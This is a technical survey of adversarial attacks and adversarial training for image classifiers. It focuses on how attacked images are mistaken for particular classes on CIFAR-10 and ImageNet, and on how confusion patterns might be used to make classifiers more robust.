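# Using class confusion patterns to improve adversarial robustness

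## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the question of where errors go

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed very slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, where much of the research takes place, people often cannot see the change, so a classifier may label a photograph a dog when it still clearly shows a cat. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the classifier on adversarial examples that are newly generated at each training step.

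The wrong answers a classifier gives under attack tend to follow a pattern. Attacked images of cats are often classified as dogs, and attacked images of cars as trucks. Several research groups have tried to use these class confusion patterns to make classifiers harder to fool. Their methods all build on the scores a classifier computes, the way an attack exploits those scores, and the standard recipe for adversarial training.

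### What a classifier computes

Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a labelled image dataset created by Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton. According to its home page, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" includes sedans and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks, so overlapping definitions do not explain why a classifier mistakes one for the other. A related dataset, CIFAR-100, has 100 classes with 600 images each.

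A neural network that sorts these images has two parts. The first and much larger part turns the image $x$ into a list of $n$ numbers, its features, written $g(x)$. The second part is a single layer that compares the features with one stored weight vector per class. In the notation of Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, the score for class $i$ is

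$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} g(x)_j \, W[i,j].$$

The score $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, and the row $W[i]$ is that class's prototype. A logit is high when the features with large positive weights in the prototype are strong. One feature can be evidence for several classes. Wei and colleagues give the example of wheels, which are evidence for both automobile and truck.

The network's answer is the class with the highest logit. To train it, one also needs probabilities, and the softmax function supplies them by exponentiating every logit and dividing by the total:

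$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. The loss is close to zero when $p_y$ is near 1, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches 0.

For a picture of a cat, a toy classifier with three classes might output logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for truck. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 71%, 26% and 4%, and the loss is 0.35. If an attack swaps the cat and dog logits, the classifier predicts dog, the probability of cat falls to 26%, and the loss rises to 1.35.

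### How an attack works

An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image. Without a limit, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Researchers therefore fix a perturbation budget ε and require that no pixel value change by more than ε. For CIFAR-10 the standard budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values a pixel can take in each colour.

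Such small changes can do so much damage because they add up across many input values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this for a linear model, which only multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction moves the output by $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so an attack at the standard budget moves the output by roughly $96m$, while changing a single value moves it by only about $0.03m$. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

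Their attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss $L$. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the direction that increases the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the idea in smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from a random point within the budget and applies

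$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big),$$

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. In training on CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on the scale of 0 to 255. Because the attack computes a fresh gradient after every step, it can follow a curved loss surface that a single FGSM step would misjudge.

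Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which raise the loss on the true class and accept any wrong answer. In a targeted attack the attacker first picks a wrong class $t$ and then lowers the loss with respect to $t$, so that the cat becomes, say, a ship. The choice of destination is explicit in one case and left to the gradient in the other. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write that gradient out for cross-entropy:

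$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i.$$

An untargeted attack thus lowers the true class's logit and raises the others, each in proportion to the probability it already has.

### Adversarial training

Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that training on attacked images helps. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 17.9% after training on a mixture of clean and attacked images. Networks trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of the FGSM examples.

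Mądry and colleagues gave the procedure the form that nearly all later work starts from:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big].$$

The formula describes two opposed searches. The inner one is the attacker's, and looks for the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss on a given image as large as possible. The outer one looks for network weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program runs a PGD attack against the current network, then updates the weights as if the attacked images were ordinary training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation needed for a training step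 with a ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step.

On CIFAR-10, the resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of clean test images, 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. A network of the same design reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so the gain in robustness came with a drop of 7.9 percentage points in clean accuracy.

Training on FGSM examples alone did not work at this budget. The network learned to handle the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and showed no robustness to PGD. Researchers have since made single-step training much more dependable. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), four runs with a safeguard against this failure averaged 50.45% on a stronger test than PGD, although a multi-step method using several times the compute still did better.

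A second recipe, TRADES, appears in the later literature about as often as the first. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two groups: images it gets wrong even when nobody has touched them, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation within the budget can push them across. TRADES has one term for each. In the form that Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training*, give, the loss for an image is

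$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot|x')\big).$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalizes the difference between the network's probabilities for the clean image and for the attacked one, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second term does not use the true label.

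The weight β sets the balance between the two. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 for a small network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. A comparison between two defences therefore means little unless it gives both accuracies, because raising β alone can increase robust accuracy while reducing clean accuracy.

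### AutoAttack and the present level of robustness

Robust accuracy is always measured under a particular attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. PGD with cross-entropy can fail when a network is extremely confident, because $p_y$ is then almost 1 and every other probability almost 0, so the gradient above nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any prediction.

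AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed as a minimum test for any new defence, combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- an untargeted PGD variant on cross-entropy, which adjusts its own step size;
- the same variant in targeted form, with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, a targeted attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, also with nine target classes;
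- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so nine targets cover every possible wrong answer. On one defence, the untargeted version of the second attack left 48.4% of images correctly classified, while the targeted version left 35.9%. Croce and Hein ran all four attacks against 49 published models. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. The drop was comparatively small for the models of Mądry and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, which scored 44.0% and 53.1%, about three points below their published figures.

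Robustness has improved a good deal since then, mostly through larger networks and more training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the public leaderboard RobustBench average 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at the 8/255 budget. The best model reaches 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, where the best classifier without adversarial training reaches 99.5%.

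The ceiling on robust accuracy may be lower than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images, and showed people the attacked images that it had misclassified. They estimate that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fit their original label, because the perturbation has changed what a person sees. Some of the errors that a benchmark counts as confusion between two classes are therefore reasonable classifications of the altered image, and no defence should be expected to remove them.

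### What the standard objective leaves out

In the toy example above, the attack changed the prediction from cat to dog and raised the loss to 1.35. The loss would have been the same if truck had received the logit of 2 and dog the logit of −1, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Robust accuracy also doesn't depend on which wrong class the model predicts. If the model still classifies 30% of a class's images correctly under attack, its robust accuracy on that class is 30%, whether it assigns the other 70% to a single neighbouring class or spreads them over nine.

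Standard training pushes down whichever wrong logit is highest, so it lowers the dog logit when an image is mistaken for a dog and the truck logit when it is mistaken for a truck. TRADES compares the probabilities for all classes, so it also penalizes the shift when an attack raises a cat image's dog probability from 20% to 60%. But both methods treat each image separately, and neither objective accounts for the fact that cats, as a class, are repeatedly misclassified as dogs.

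Zhao and colleagues criticise existing methods for training on data in which a few classes have most of the examples. They write that these methods treat each class's robust error in isolation, "without considering where those errors are directed". The same criticism applies to ordinary adversarial training on balanced data. But using information about where errors go might not make a network more robust. The pattern of errors might only reflect similarities between classes, such as cats looking like dogs, that the network has already learned from the images. An attacker who knows about the defence might also choose a different wrong class.

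A designer could use confusion patterns in five places. The simplest option is to leave training unchanged and adjust the finished prediction. If attacked cats are usually classified as dogs, a prediction of "dog" on a suspicious image is some evidence for "cat". The other four options change the min-max objective. The designer can replace the label $y$ with a soft label, which gives a cat image a small probability of being a dog and almost none of being a truck, or add a term to the loss $L$ that pushes apart the classes that attacks most often confuse. The inner maximisation can target a chosen wrong class instead of following the gradient to the nearest one. The average over images can give more weight to the classes that lose the most accuracy under attack, or to those with few training examples.

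## Measuring which classes attacked images are mistaken for

Robust accuracy is the fraction of attacked images that a network still classifies correctly. A robust confusion matrix also records which classes the network mistakes the other images for. It is a table with one row for each source class (the true class of the image) and one column for each class the network can predict.

### Building the matrix

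The tester attacks every image in a labelled set, notes its source class $i$ and the class $j$ that the network now predicts, and adds one to the cell $M_{ij}$. Dividing each cell by the total of its row gives

$$P_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij}}{\sum_k M_{ik}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues use this formula, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. $P_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s attacked images that the network predicts as class $j$. The diagonal cell $P_{ii}$ is the robust accuracy of class $i$, and the other cells in the row are the shares mistaken for each of the other classes.

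*Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the true classes in the columns and sets the diagonal to zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class. Anyone comparing two published matrices should first check which axis holds the true class.

Suppose a tester attacks 200 images of cats, 100 of dogs and 100 of trucks, with these results (shares of the row in brackets):

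| Source class | Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (200 images) | 80 (0.40) | 96 (0.48) | 24 (0.12) |
| Dog (100 images) | 30 (0.30) | 65 (0.65) | 5 (0.05) |
| Truck (100 images) | 15 (0.15) | 5 (0.05) | 80 (0.80) |

The model mistakes 0.48 of attacked cat images for dogs and 0.30 of attacked dog images for cats. The raw counts differ by more, a ratio of over three to one, because the set has twice as many cats as dogs.

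A tester can also leave out the correct predictions and divide by the errors alone. By this measure, 80% of the misclassified cat images are labelled as dogs (96 of 120), and 86% of the misclassified dog images are labelled as cats (30 of 35). Dividing by all predictions shows how much accuracy a class loses to each other class. Dividing by errors alone is better for comparing networks of different robustness, because each row then adds up to one over the wrong classes.

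### Choices that change the result

A confusion matrix describes a network under one attack. An untargeted attack gives one wrong class per image, the one the gradient happened to lead to, but other wrong classes may also be reachable. To find them, a tester can run a targeted attack towards each wrong class in turn and record how often each succeeds. One image may then count in several cells, so the rows no longer add up to one. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, point out that attacking every class usually fools a network more often than a single untargeted attack does, but takes too much computation to be practical when there are many classes. The matrix built from targeted attacks is the relevant one when the attacker knows about the defence.

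Weak attacks miss some of a network's errors, and they miss more in some classes than in others. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained by the standard recipe. Switching from single-step FGSM to PGD cut robust accuracy from 81.2% to 71.6% for automobiles and from 41.5% to 25.3% for cats. A confusion matrix built with FGSM would therefore have missed more errors on cats than on automobiles. A larger perturbation budget also causes more misclassifications, so two matrices are comparable only at the same budget.

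Choosing which images to attack is harder. A method that uses the matrix during training should not use the test set, so Zhao and colleagues attack a subset of the training images. But a network behaves differently on images it was trained on. When Jin and colleagues ran AutoAttack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the weakest class on the training images was not the weakest on the test images. A matrix built from training images can therefore lead a defence to focus on the wrong class. Using a held-out set avoids this but leaves less data for training. Rows with few images will be noisy in either case.

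Finally, the interpretation of a cell depends on how the network was trained. A network trained normally gets almost every attacked image wrong, so on CIFAR-10 each wrong class receives about 11% of a row on average. In an adversarially trained network with 50% robust accuracy, the average is about 6%. A cell of 0.25 therefore shows a much stronger bias toward that class in the adversarially trained network.

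### Errors stay mostly within groups of similar classes

Tian and colleagues produced matrices for adversarially trained networks on six datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 (ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). On all six, the networks mainly confused classes that resemble each other. In SVHN, they often mistook sixes for eights and eights for sixes. In CIFAR-10 and STL-10, they mistook animals mostly for other animals and vehicles mostly for other vehicles, and they rarely classified STL-10 dogs as trucks.

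They also published a complete row for the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set. The network was trained with TRADES and attacked with a variant of PGD that rescales the logits.

| Predicted class | Clean cat images | Attacked cat images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 |
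| Truck | 14 | 33 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 |

Dog is the most common wrong answer, but it accounts for only 34% of the 738 errors under attack. The wrong answer is much easier to predict by group than by class. The five other animals received 87% of the errors, compared with the 56% expected if errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Without any attack, 30% of the network's errors on cats went to dog and 86% went to animals. The attack multiplied the errors by two and a half but left their distribution almost unchanged. At least for cats, a confusion matrix from clean images would have predicted most of the pattern under attack.

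Tian and colleagues then tested what happens when the most common wrong class is no longer available. In another of their matrices, the network had classified 200 attacked cat images as dogs. They removed all dog images from the training set, retrained the network and attacked it again. The new network classified 119 of the 200 cat images correctly and mistook the other 81, about 40%, for other classes.

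Similarity here includes the background of an image. When Tian and colleagues gave the digits of MNIST coloured backgrounds, the network confused digits that shared a background. They also replaced the backgrounds of the 1,000 cat images with plain white. The network then classified 403 of the attacked cats correctly, up from 262, and mistook 136 for dogs, down from 254. On clean images, the number of cats it classified correctly rose only slightly, from 710 to 742.

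Schwinn and colleagues averaged the confusion matrices of 19 networks from different research groups, all trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10. The averaged matrix had only a few large values. Some were for classes that look alike, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck. Others were for classes that people would rarely mix up but that often share a background: airplane and ship, deer and frog, and deer and bird. Because deer is confused with both frog and bird, the classes do not divide into separate pairs.

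The networks also tended to fail on the same images. Under attack, the 17 most robust networks all misclassified the same 2,471 of the 10,000 test images and all classified another 3,319 correctly. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from the dataset and would reappear in a new network trained on it.

These networks are several years old, and most had a robust accuracy between 45% and 65%, well below the current best, so the exact percentages are out of date. The order of the classes seems to have changed less. Tian and colleagues tested four defences against five attacks each, and automobile was the most robust class and cat the least in all 20 combinations. *GF-Score* (2026) reports cat as the least robust class in 13 of 17 CIFAR-10 models, and automobile as the most robust in 10.

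### Is the confusion symmetric?

Mei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Interpreting and Utilizing Symmetry Property in Adversarial Examples*, argued that confusion under attack is nearly symmetric. For example, if attacked cats are often mistaken for dogs, attacked dogs are mistaken for cats almost equally often. They mainly measured ordinarily trained networks, and they call the cell $P_{ij}$ the "attack proportion" from $i$ to $j$. Single cells could be very large. In MNIST, 44.75% of attacked threes were classified as fives, and in CIFAR-10, 32.10% of attacked airplanes were classified as birds.

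They called two classes symmetric if the shares in the two directions differed by less than a tolerance, $|P_{ij} - P_{ji}| < \tau$, and counted how many of CIFAR-10's 45 class pairs met this condition. They used two common image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-34.

| Tolerance | VGG-16 under FGSM | VGG-16 under PGD | ResNet-34 under FGSM | ResNet-34 under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 71.1% | 71.1% | 71.1% |
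| 0.1 | 86.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 91.1% |
| 0.2 | 95.6% | 97.8% | 95.6% | 100% |

The test behind these percentages is weak. Each row adds up to one over ten classes, so the average cell is 0.1. Two cells that are both below 0.1 always agree to within 0.1, whether or not the classes are related. In the three-class example above, all three pairs pass with a threshold of 0.2, even though cats are mistaken for dogs 1.6 times as often as dogs are mistaken for cats.

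These figures are weak evidence that confusion is symmetric, because a one-sided matrix can score about as well. In a made-up example, ten classes form a ring, and each class has 28% of its attacked images mistaken for the next class and 9% for each of the other eight. No two classes are most often mistaken for each other. Yet the two rates are equal in 35 of the 45 pairs and differ by 0.19 in the other ten, so the matrix scores 78% at tolerances of 0.05 and 0.1, and 100% at 0.2. The real networks score lower than this at 0.05, no higher at 0.2, and 7 to 13 percentage points higher at 0.1.

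A fairer test would shuffle the wrong-class cells within each row many times and check whether the real matrix has more matching pairs than the shuffled ones. Another option is to look only at the large cells, which are the ones a defence would act on. Mei and colleagues did something similar by picking out "maximum symmetry pairs", in which each class is the other's most common wrong answer. Examples are cat and dog, and automobile and truck. Mei and colleagues report that these pairs stayed the same throughout adversarial training, even though the shares shifted.

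The evidence that certain pairs of classes are most often mistaken for each other is therefore better than the evidence that the whole matrix is symmetric. Tian et al. and Schwinn et al. also describe their matrices as roughly or largely symmetric, but they judged this by eye. How much symmetry matters depends on the defence. A loss term that pushes cats and dogs apart requires only the pair, while a method that infers the source class from a prediction of "dog" requires the share of images mistaken in each direction.

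### Classes that absorb the errors of others

The matrix's columns show which classes the network wrongly predicts most often. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) measures this with a Class False Positive Score, which for a class $c$ is the number of images from other classes that the network predicts as $c$, divided by the total number of errors. If errors were spread evenly over ten classes, each class would score 0.1.

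In the three-class example, dog has a score of 0.58 (101 of 175 errors), partly because the example has extra cat images. With equal numbers of images per class, the score would be 0.46, so the measure is easiest to interpret on balanced data such as CIFAR-10.

Medi and colleagues applied it to six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks of different designs. On clean images, cat and airplane had comparatively high scores, while bird, deer and dog had low scores despite their poor accuracy. Cat still had the highest score on images with noise, blur or other everyday damage. Under a 20-step PGD attack at the standard budget, deer had the fewest correct predictions, and cat stood out as the class that images from many other classes were mistaken for.

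This result also shows that the averaged matrix cannot be fully symmetric. In a symmetric matrix with classes of equal size, each class receives as many errors as it gives up, because its row and column contain the same numbers. The class that loses the most images would therefore also absorb the most, but Medi and colleagues found that these were two different classes, deer and cat.

Medi and colleagues then ran targeted attacks on one of the networks, with a budget of only 2/255, and reached the target class more often when it was cat than when it was deer. A defender who looked only at robust accuracy would have concentrated on deer and missed that it is easier to push images into the cat class. They suggest that cat images vary so much that the region the network labels "cat" borders the regions of nearly every other class, though they did not test this explanation.

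### Datasets with hundreds of classes

A full confusion matrix for ImageNet has a million cells, but the validation set has only 50 images per class. Researchers have therefore measured how highly the network ranked the wrong class before the attack, which is simpler.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) started from 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly. They computed perturbations against one network and recorded the predictions of another, which gave 289,244 successful adversarial examples. In 59.6% of them, the wrong class, out of 999 possible, was one that the second network had ranked second or third for the clean image, behind the true class. In 71.1%, it was one that the network had ranked second to fifth.

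They also sorted the errors by ImageNet's hierarchy of categories. Of the adversarial examples made from images of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were mistaken for another class in that group. The figure was 71.4% for birds and 44.3% for hoofed mammals. But the canine group has 130 classes, so 13% of its errors would fall inside it if they were spread evenly over all wrong classes. For hoofed mammals, which have only 17 classes, the share would be less than 2%. Relative to chance, errors are therefore more concentrated within the group for hoofed mammals than for canines.

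The experiment has limited relevance to adversarial training because it used normally trained networks and a PGD budget of 38/255, almost five times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Ozbulak and colleagues chose this budget so that enough adversarial examples made for one network would also fool another.

*On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) tests direct attacks on networks using Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. It compares FGSM with DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary. The table shows how often the new prediction was a class that the network had ranked highly for the clean image.

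| Network and attack | Second most likely class | Second to fifth most likely |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, FGSM | 29.90% | 58.24% |
| ResNet-50, FGSM | 41.10% | 73.87% |
| AlexNet, DeepFool | 73.40% | 97.14% |
| ResNet-50, DeepFool | 65.79% | 92.10% |

The ranking starts from the network's top prediction, which was often wrong. ResNet-50 classified only 54.25% of the clean images correctly. The attacks therefore moved images to a class near the original prediction but not always near the true class.

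These rankings are specific to each image, whereas a confusion matrix combines all images of a class in one row. A network may rank dog second for one cat photograph and frog second for another. Under attack, the two images can be mistaken for different classes even when each image's ranking closely predicts the mistake, so the matrix makes the errors look less predictable than they are.

### Where the pattern is weak or one-sided

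Li and colleagues found that the pattern depends on how confident the network must be in the wrong class. When they modified FGSM to require a probability of at least 0.9 for the wrong class, they could identify the original class from the new prediction only about half as often as before. Their explanation is that an attack cannot always reach such high confidence in the nearest class, so it sometimes produces a different one.

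In other cases, images from many classes are mistaken for the same class. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that passes ImageNet pictures through a small image filter. With mild distortion, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet ended in the class "window screen", compared with the 0.1% expected if they were spread evenly across classes. With stronger distortion, the most common class was "swing", at 20.1%. The five most common classes at the two strengths did not overlap, so a confusion matrix measured at one strength would not have helped predict them at the other.

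Adversarially trained networks can behave like this too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied aerial and satellite images that record hundreds of wavelengths of light. On a dataset from Pavia, the networks misclassified images from many classes as "meadows", and on one from Salinas, as "grapes untrained". The errors were spread more evenly on two sets of ordinary optical satellite images. The researchers attribute the difference to the strong correlations between neighbouring wavelengths. One of their two remedies also gives rare classes more weight, so unequal class sizes may be part of the cause. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that images from rare classes were mistaken for common ones.

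For a defender, a pair of classes that are often confused is much more useful than a single class that images of every kind are mistaken for. If most attacked images classified as "truck" are of automobiles, that prediction is a strong clue that the original image showed an automobile. A prediction of "window screen" may be a sign of an attack, but if images of every kind are classified that way, it gives almost no information about what the original image showed.

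## Why untargeted attacks favour certain classes

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes untargeted attacks as ones that don't specify which wrong class the model should predict. Yet attacked images end up in a few wrong classes far more often than in the rest. Much of this imbalance comes from the gradient that the attack follows.

### How strongly each wrong class pulls

Cross-entropy can be written as $L = -z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$. Each logit is the product of the features $g(x)$ and a prototype, written $w_k$ here for short, so changing the features changes $z_k$ at the rate $w_k$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the features is therefore

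$$\nabla_g L = -w_y + \sum_k p_k w_k = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j \,(w_j - w_y).$$

The second step uses the fact that the probabilities add up to one. The difference $w_j - w_y$ is the direction in which the logit of class $j$ increases fastest relative to the true class's logit. The attack follows a sum of these directions, each weighted by the current probability of its wrong class. The earlier layers of the network determine which pixel changes produce that movement.

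If a network gives a picture of a cat the probabilities cat 0.70, dog 0.20, deer 0.07 and truck 0.03, the three wrong classes total 0.30. Each wrong class's share of that total is its weight in the first step of an untargeted attack. Dog has two thirds of the weight, deer 23% and truck 10%, so the first step is mostly towards dog.

These shares do not depend on how confident the network is in the true class. Dividing each weight by $1 - p_y$ gives

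$$\nabla_g L = (1 - p_y) \sum_{j \neq y} q_j \,(w_j - w_y), \qquad q_j = \frac{p_j}{1 - p_y},$$

where the shares $q_j$ add up to one. The factor $1 - p_y$ only changes the length of the gradient, and FGSM and PGD ignore the length because they use only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

### How repeated steps enlarge the lead

PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so a wrong class that has gained probability has more influence on the next step. As a simplified example, suppose the four prototypes have length one and are at right angles to one another, and the attacker can move the features directly, by twice the gradient at each step. Each wrong logit then rises by $2p_j$, and the cat logit falls by $2(1 - p_y)$.

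| Steps taken | Cat | Dog | Deer | Truck | Dog's share of the pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 67% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 83% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 94% |

Dog starts with the highest probability among the wrong classes, so its logit rises fastest, which raises its probability further. Deer's probability rises slightly at first and then falls.

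The assumption of right angles matters because similar classes may well have similar prototypes. If the dog prototype overlaps with the cat prototype, moving the features away from cat also moves them away from dog. If the product of the two prototypes is $c$ instead of zero, the dog logit rises by $2(0.20 - 0.30c)$ in the first step, while the deer logit still rises by $2 \times 0.07$. Once $c$ exceeds about 0.43, deer gains faster than dog, even though dog has almost three times the weight. Similarity therefore gives a wrong class a high probability to begin with, but also makes that class harder to separate from the true one.

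### The claim that untargeted attacks are targeted

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, concluded from a similar calculation that "untargeted adversaries are actually targeted", and built a training method on it. Their lemma covers a model that "predicts the labels perfectly on clean data". In the notation used here, it reads

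$$\nabla_x L = \Big[\sum_{j \neq y} p_j \, w_j\Big] \nabla_x g(x).$$

Hou and colleagues then asked what makes some $p_j$ larger than others. A logit equals the length of the prototype, times the length of the features, times the cosine of the angle between them. On CIFAR-10 the prototype lengths hardly differ. In each of the three ordinarily trained networks listed in the paper's 2022 preprint, the longest is only 5% to 7% longer than the shortest. The differences between an image's logits therefore come mostly from the angles. The paper calls the wrong classes at a small angle to an image's features its "hard-class pairs", and describes them as the attack's virtual targets.

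Softmax amplifies differences in angle. If the features have length 5 (the default in their training method) and the prototypes have length 1, a wrong class with a cosine of 0.5 pulls about 7.4 times ($e^{2}$) as hard as one with a cosine of 0.1.

The lemma's weak point is that its proof sets $p_y = 1$ to remove the term $(p_y - 1)w_y$ from the gradient. If the true class has a probability of exactly one, every other $p_j$ is zero and the whole gradient vanishes, so the attack the lemma describes cannot take a step. A model can also classify every clean image correctly without being certain, and then the missing term is not small. In the cat example, cat's prototype has a weight of −0.30, which is larger in magnitude than dog's 0.20.

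Keeping the term does not change the conclusion. Each $w_j$ becomes $w_j - w_y$, the weights $p_j$ stay the same, and the most probable wrong class still has the largest weight. Adversarially trained networks are usually far from certain. Schwinn and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.67 on most of the robust networks they studied, close to the 0.70 in the example.

When a network is very confident, its large logits make an untargeted attack more like one targeted at the leading wrong class. Doubling all the logits in the example leaves the prediction unchanged, but it raises cat's probability to 0.91 and dog's share of the pull from 67% to 87%. If the logits keep growing, the computer eventually rounds the gradient to zero and the attack stops working. Croce and Hein found a published defence in which this had happened to almost every pixel, and PGD worked again once they divided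 the logits by a constant. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) introduced the FAB attack, which avoids the problem by using gradients of the differences between logits.

Hou and colleagues also attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified over 40% of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. In a two-dimensional plot of 1,000 images' features, the cats and dogs were close together. Both observations fit the theory, but neither is a test of it. The researchers did not check whether an image's own probabilities predicted the class it ended up in, or whether changing the angles would have changed the errors.

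### The nearest boundary may belong to another class

An attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount needs a wrong class that such a change can reach. The gradient favours the most probable wrong class, which may not be the easiest to reach. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines the attacker's best case as the wrong class that is easiest to reach, found by attacking every wrong class.

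Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, worked out the distance to each boundary. An image crosses from class $y$ to class $j$ when the gap $z_y - z_j$ falls to zero. If an attacker may change each pixel value by up to ε, the gap can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values in its gradient, as long as the network behaves linearly. The smallest budget that reaches class $j$ is therefore

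$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_j)\|_1}.$$

The probabilities determine only the numerator of this fraction. In the cat example, the logit gap is $\ln(0.70/0.20) = 1.25$ for dog, 2.30 for deer and 3.15 for truck. The next table uses invented gradients to show how the order of these classes can change.

| Wrong class | Logit gap to cat | Sum of the gap's gradient | Budget needed |
|---|---|---|---|
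| Dog | 1.25 | 30 | 10.6/255 |
| Deer | 2.30 | 80 | 7.3/255 |
| Truck | 3.15 | 60 | 13.4/255 |

At the standard budget of 8/255, an attacker can make the classifier label this cat image a deer but not a dog. An untargeted attack still gives the dog class two thirds of the weight in its first step, and may use much of its budget on pixel changes that cannot succeed.

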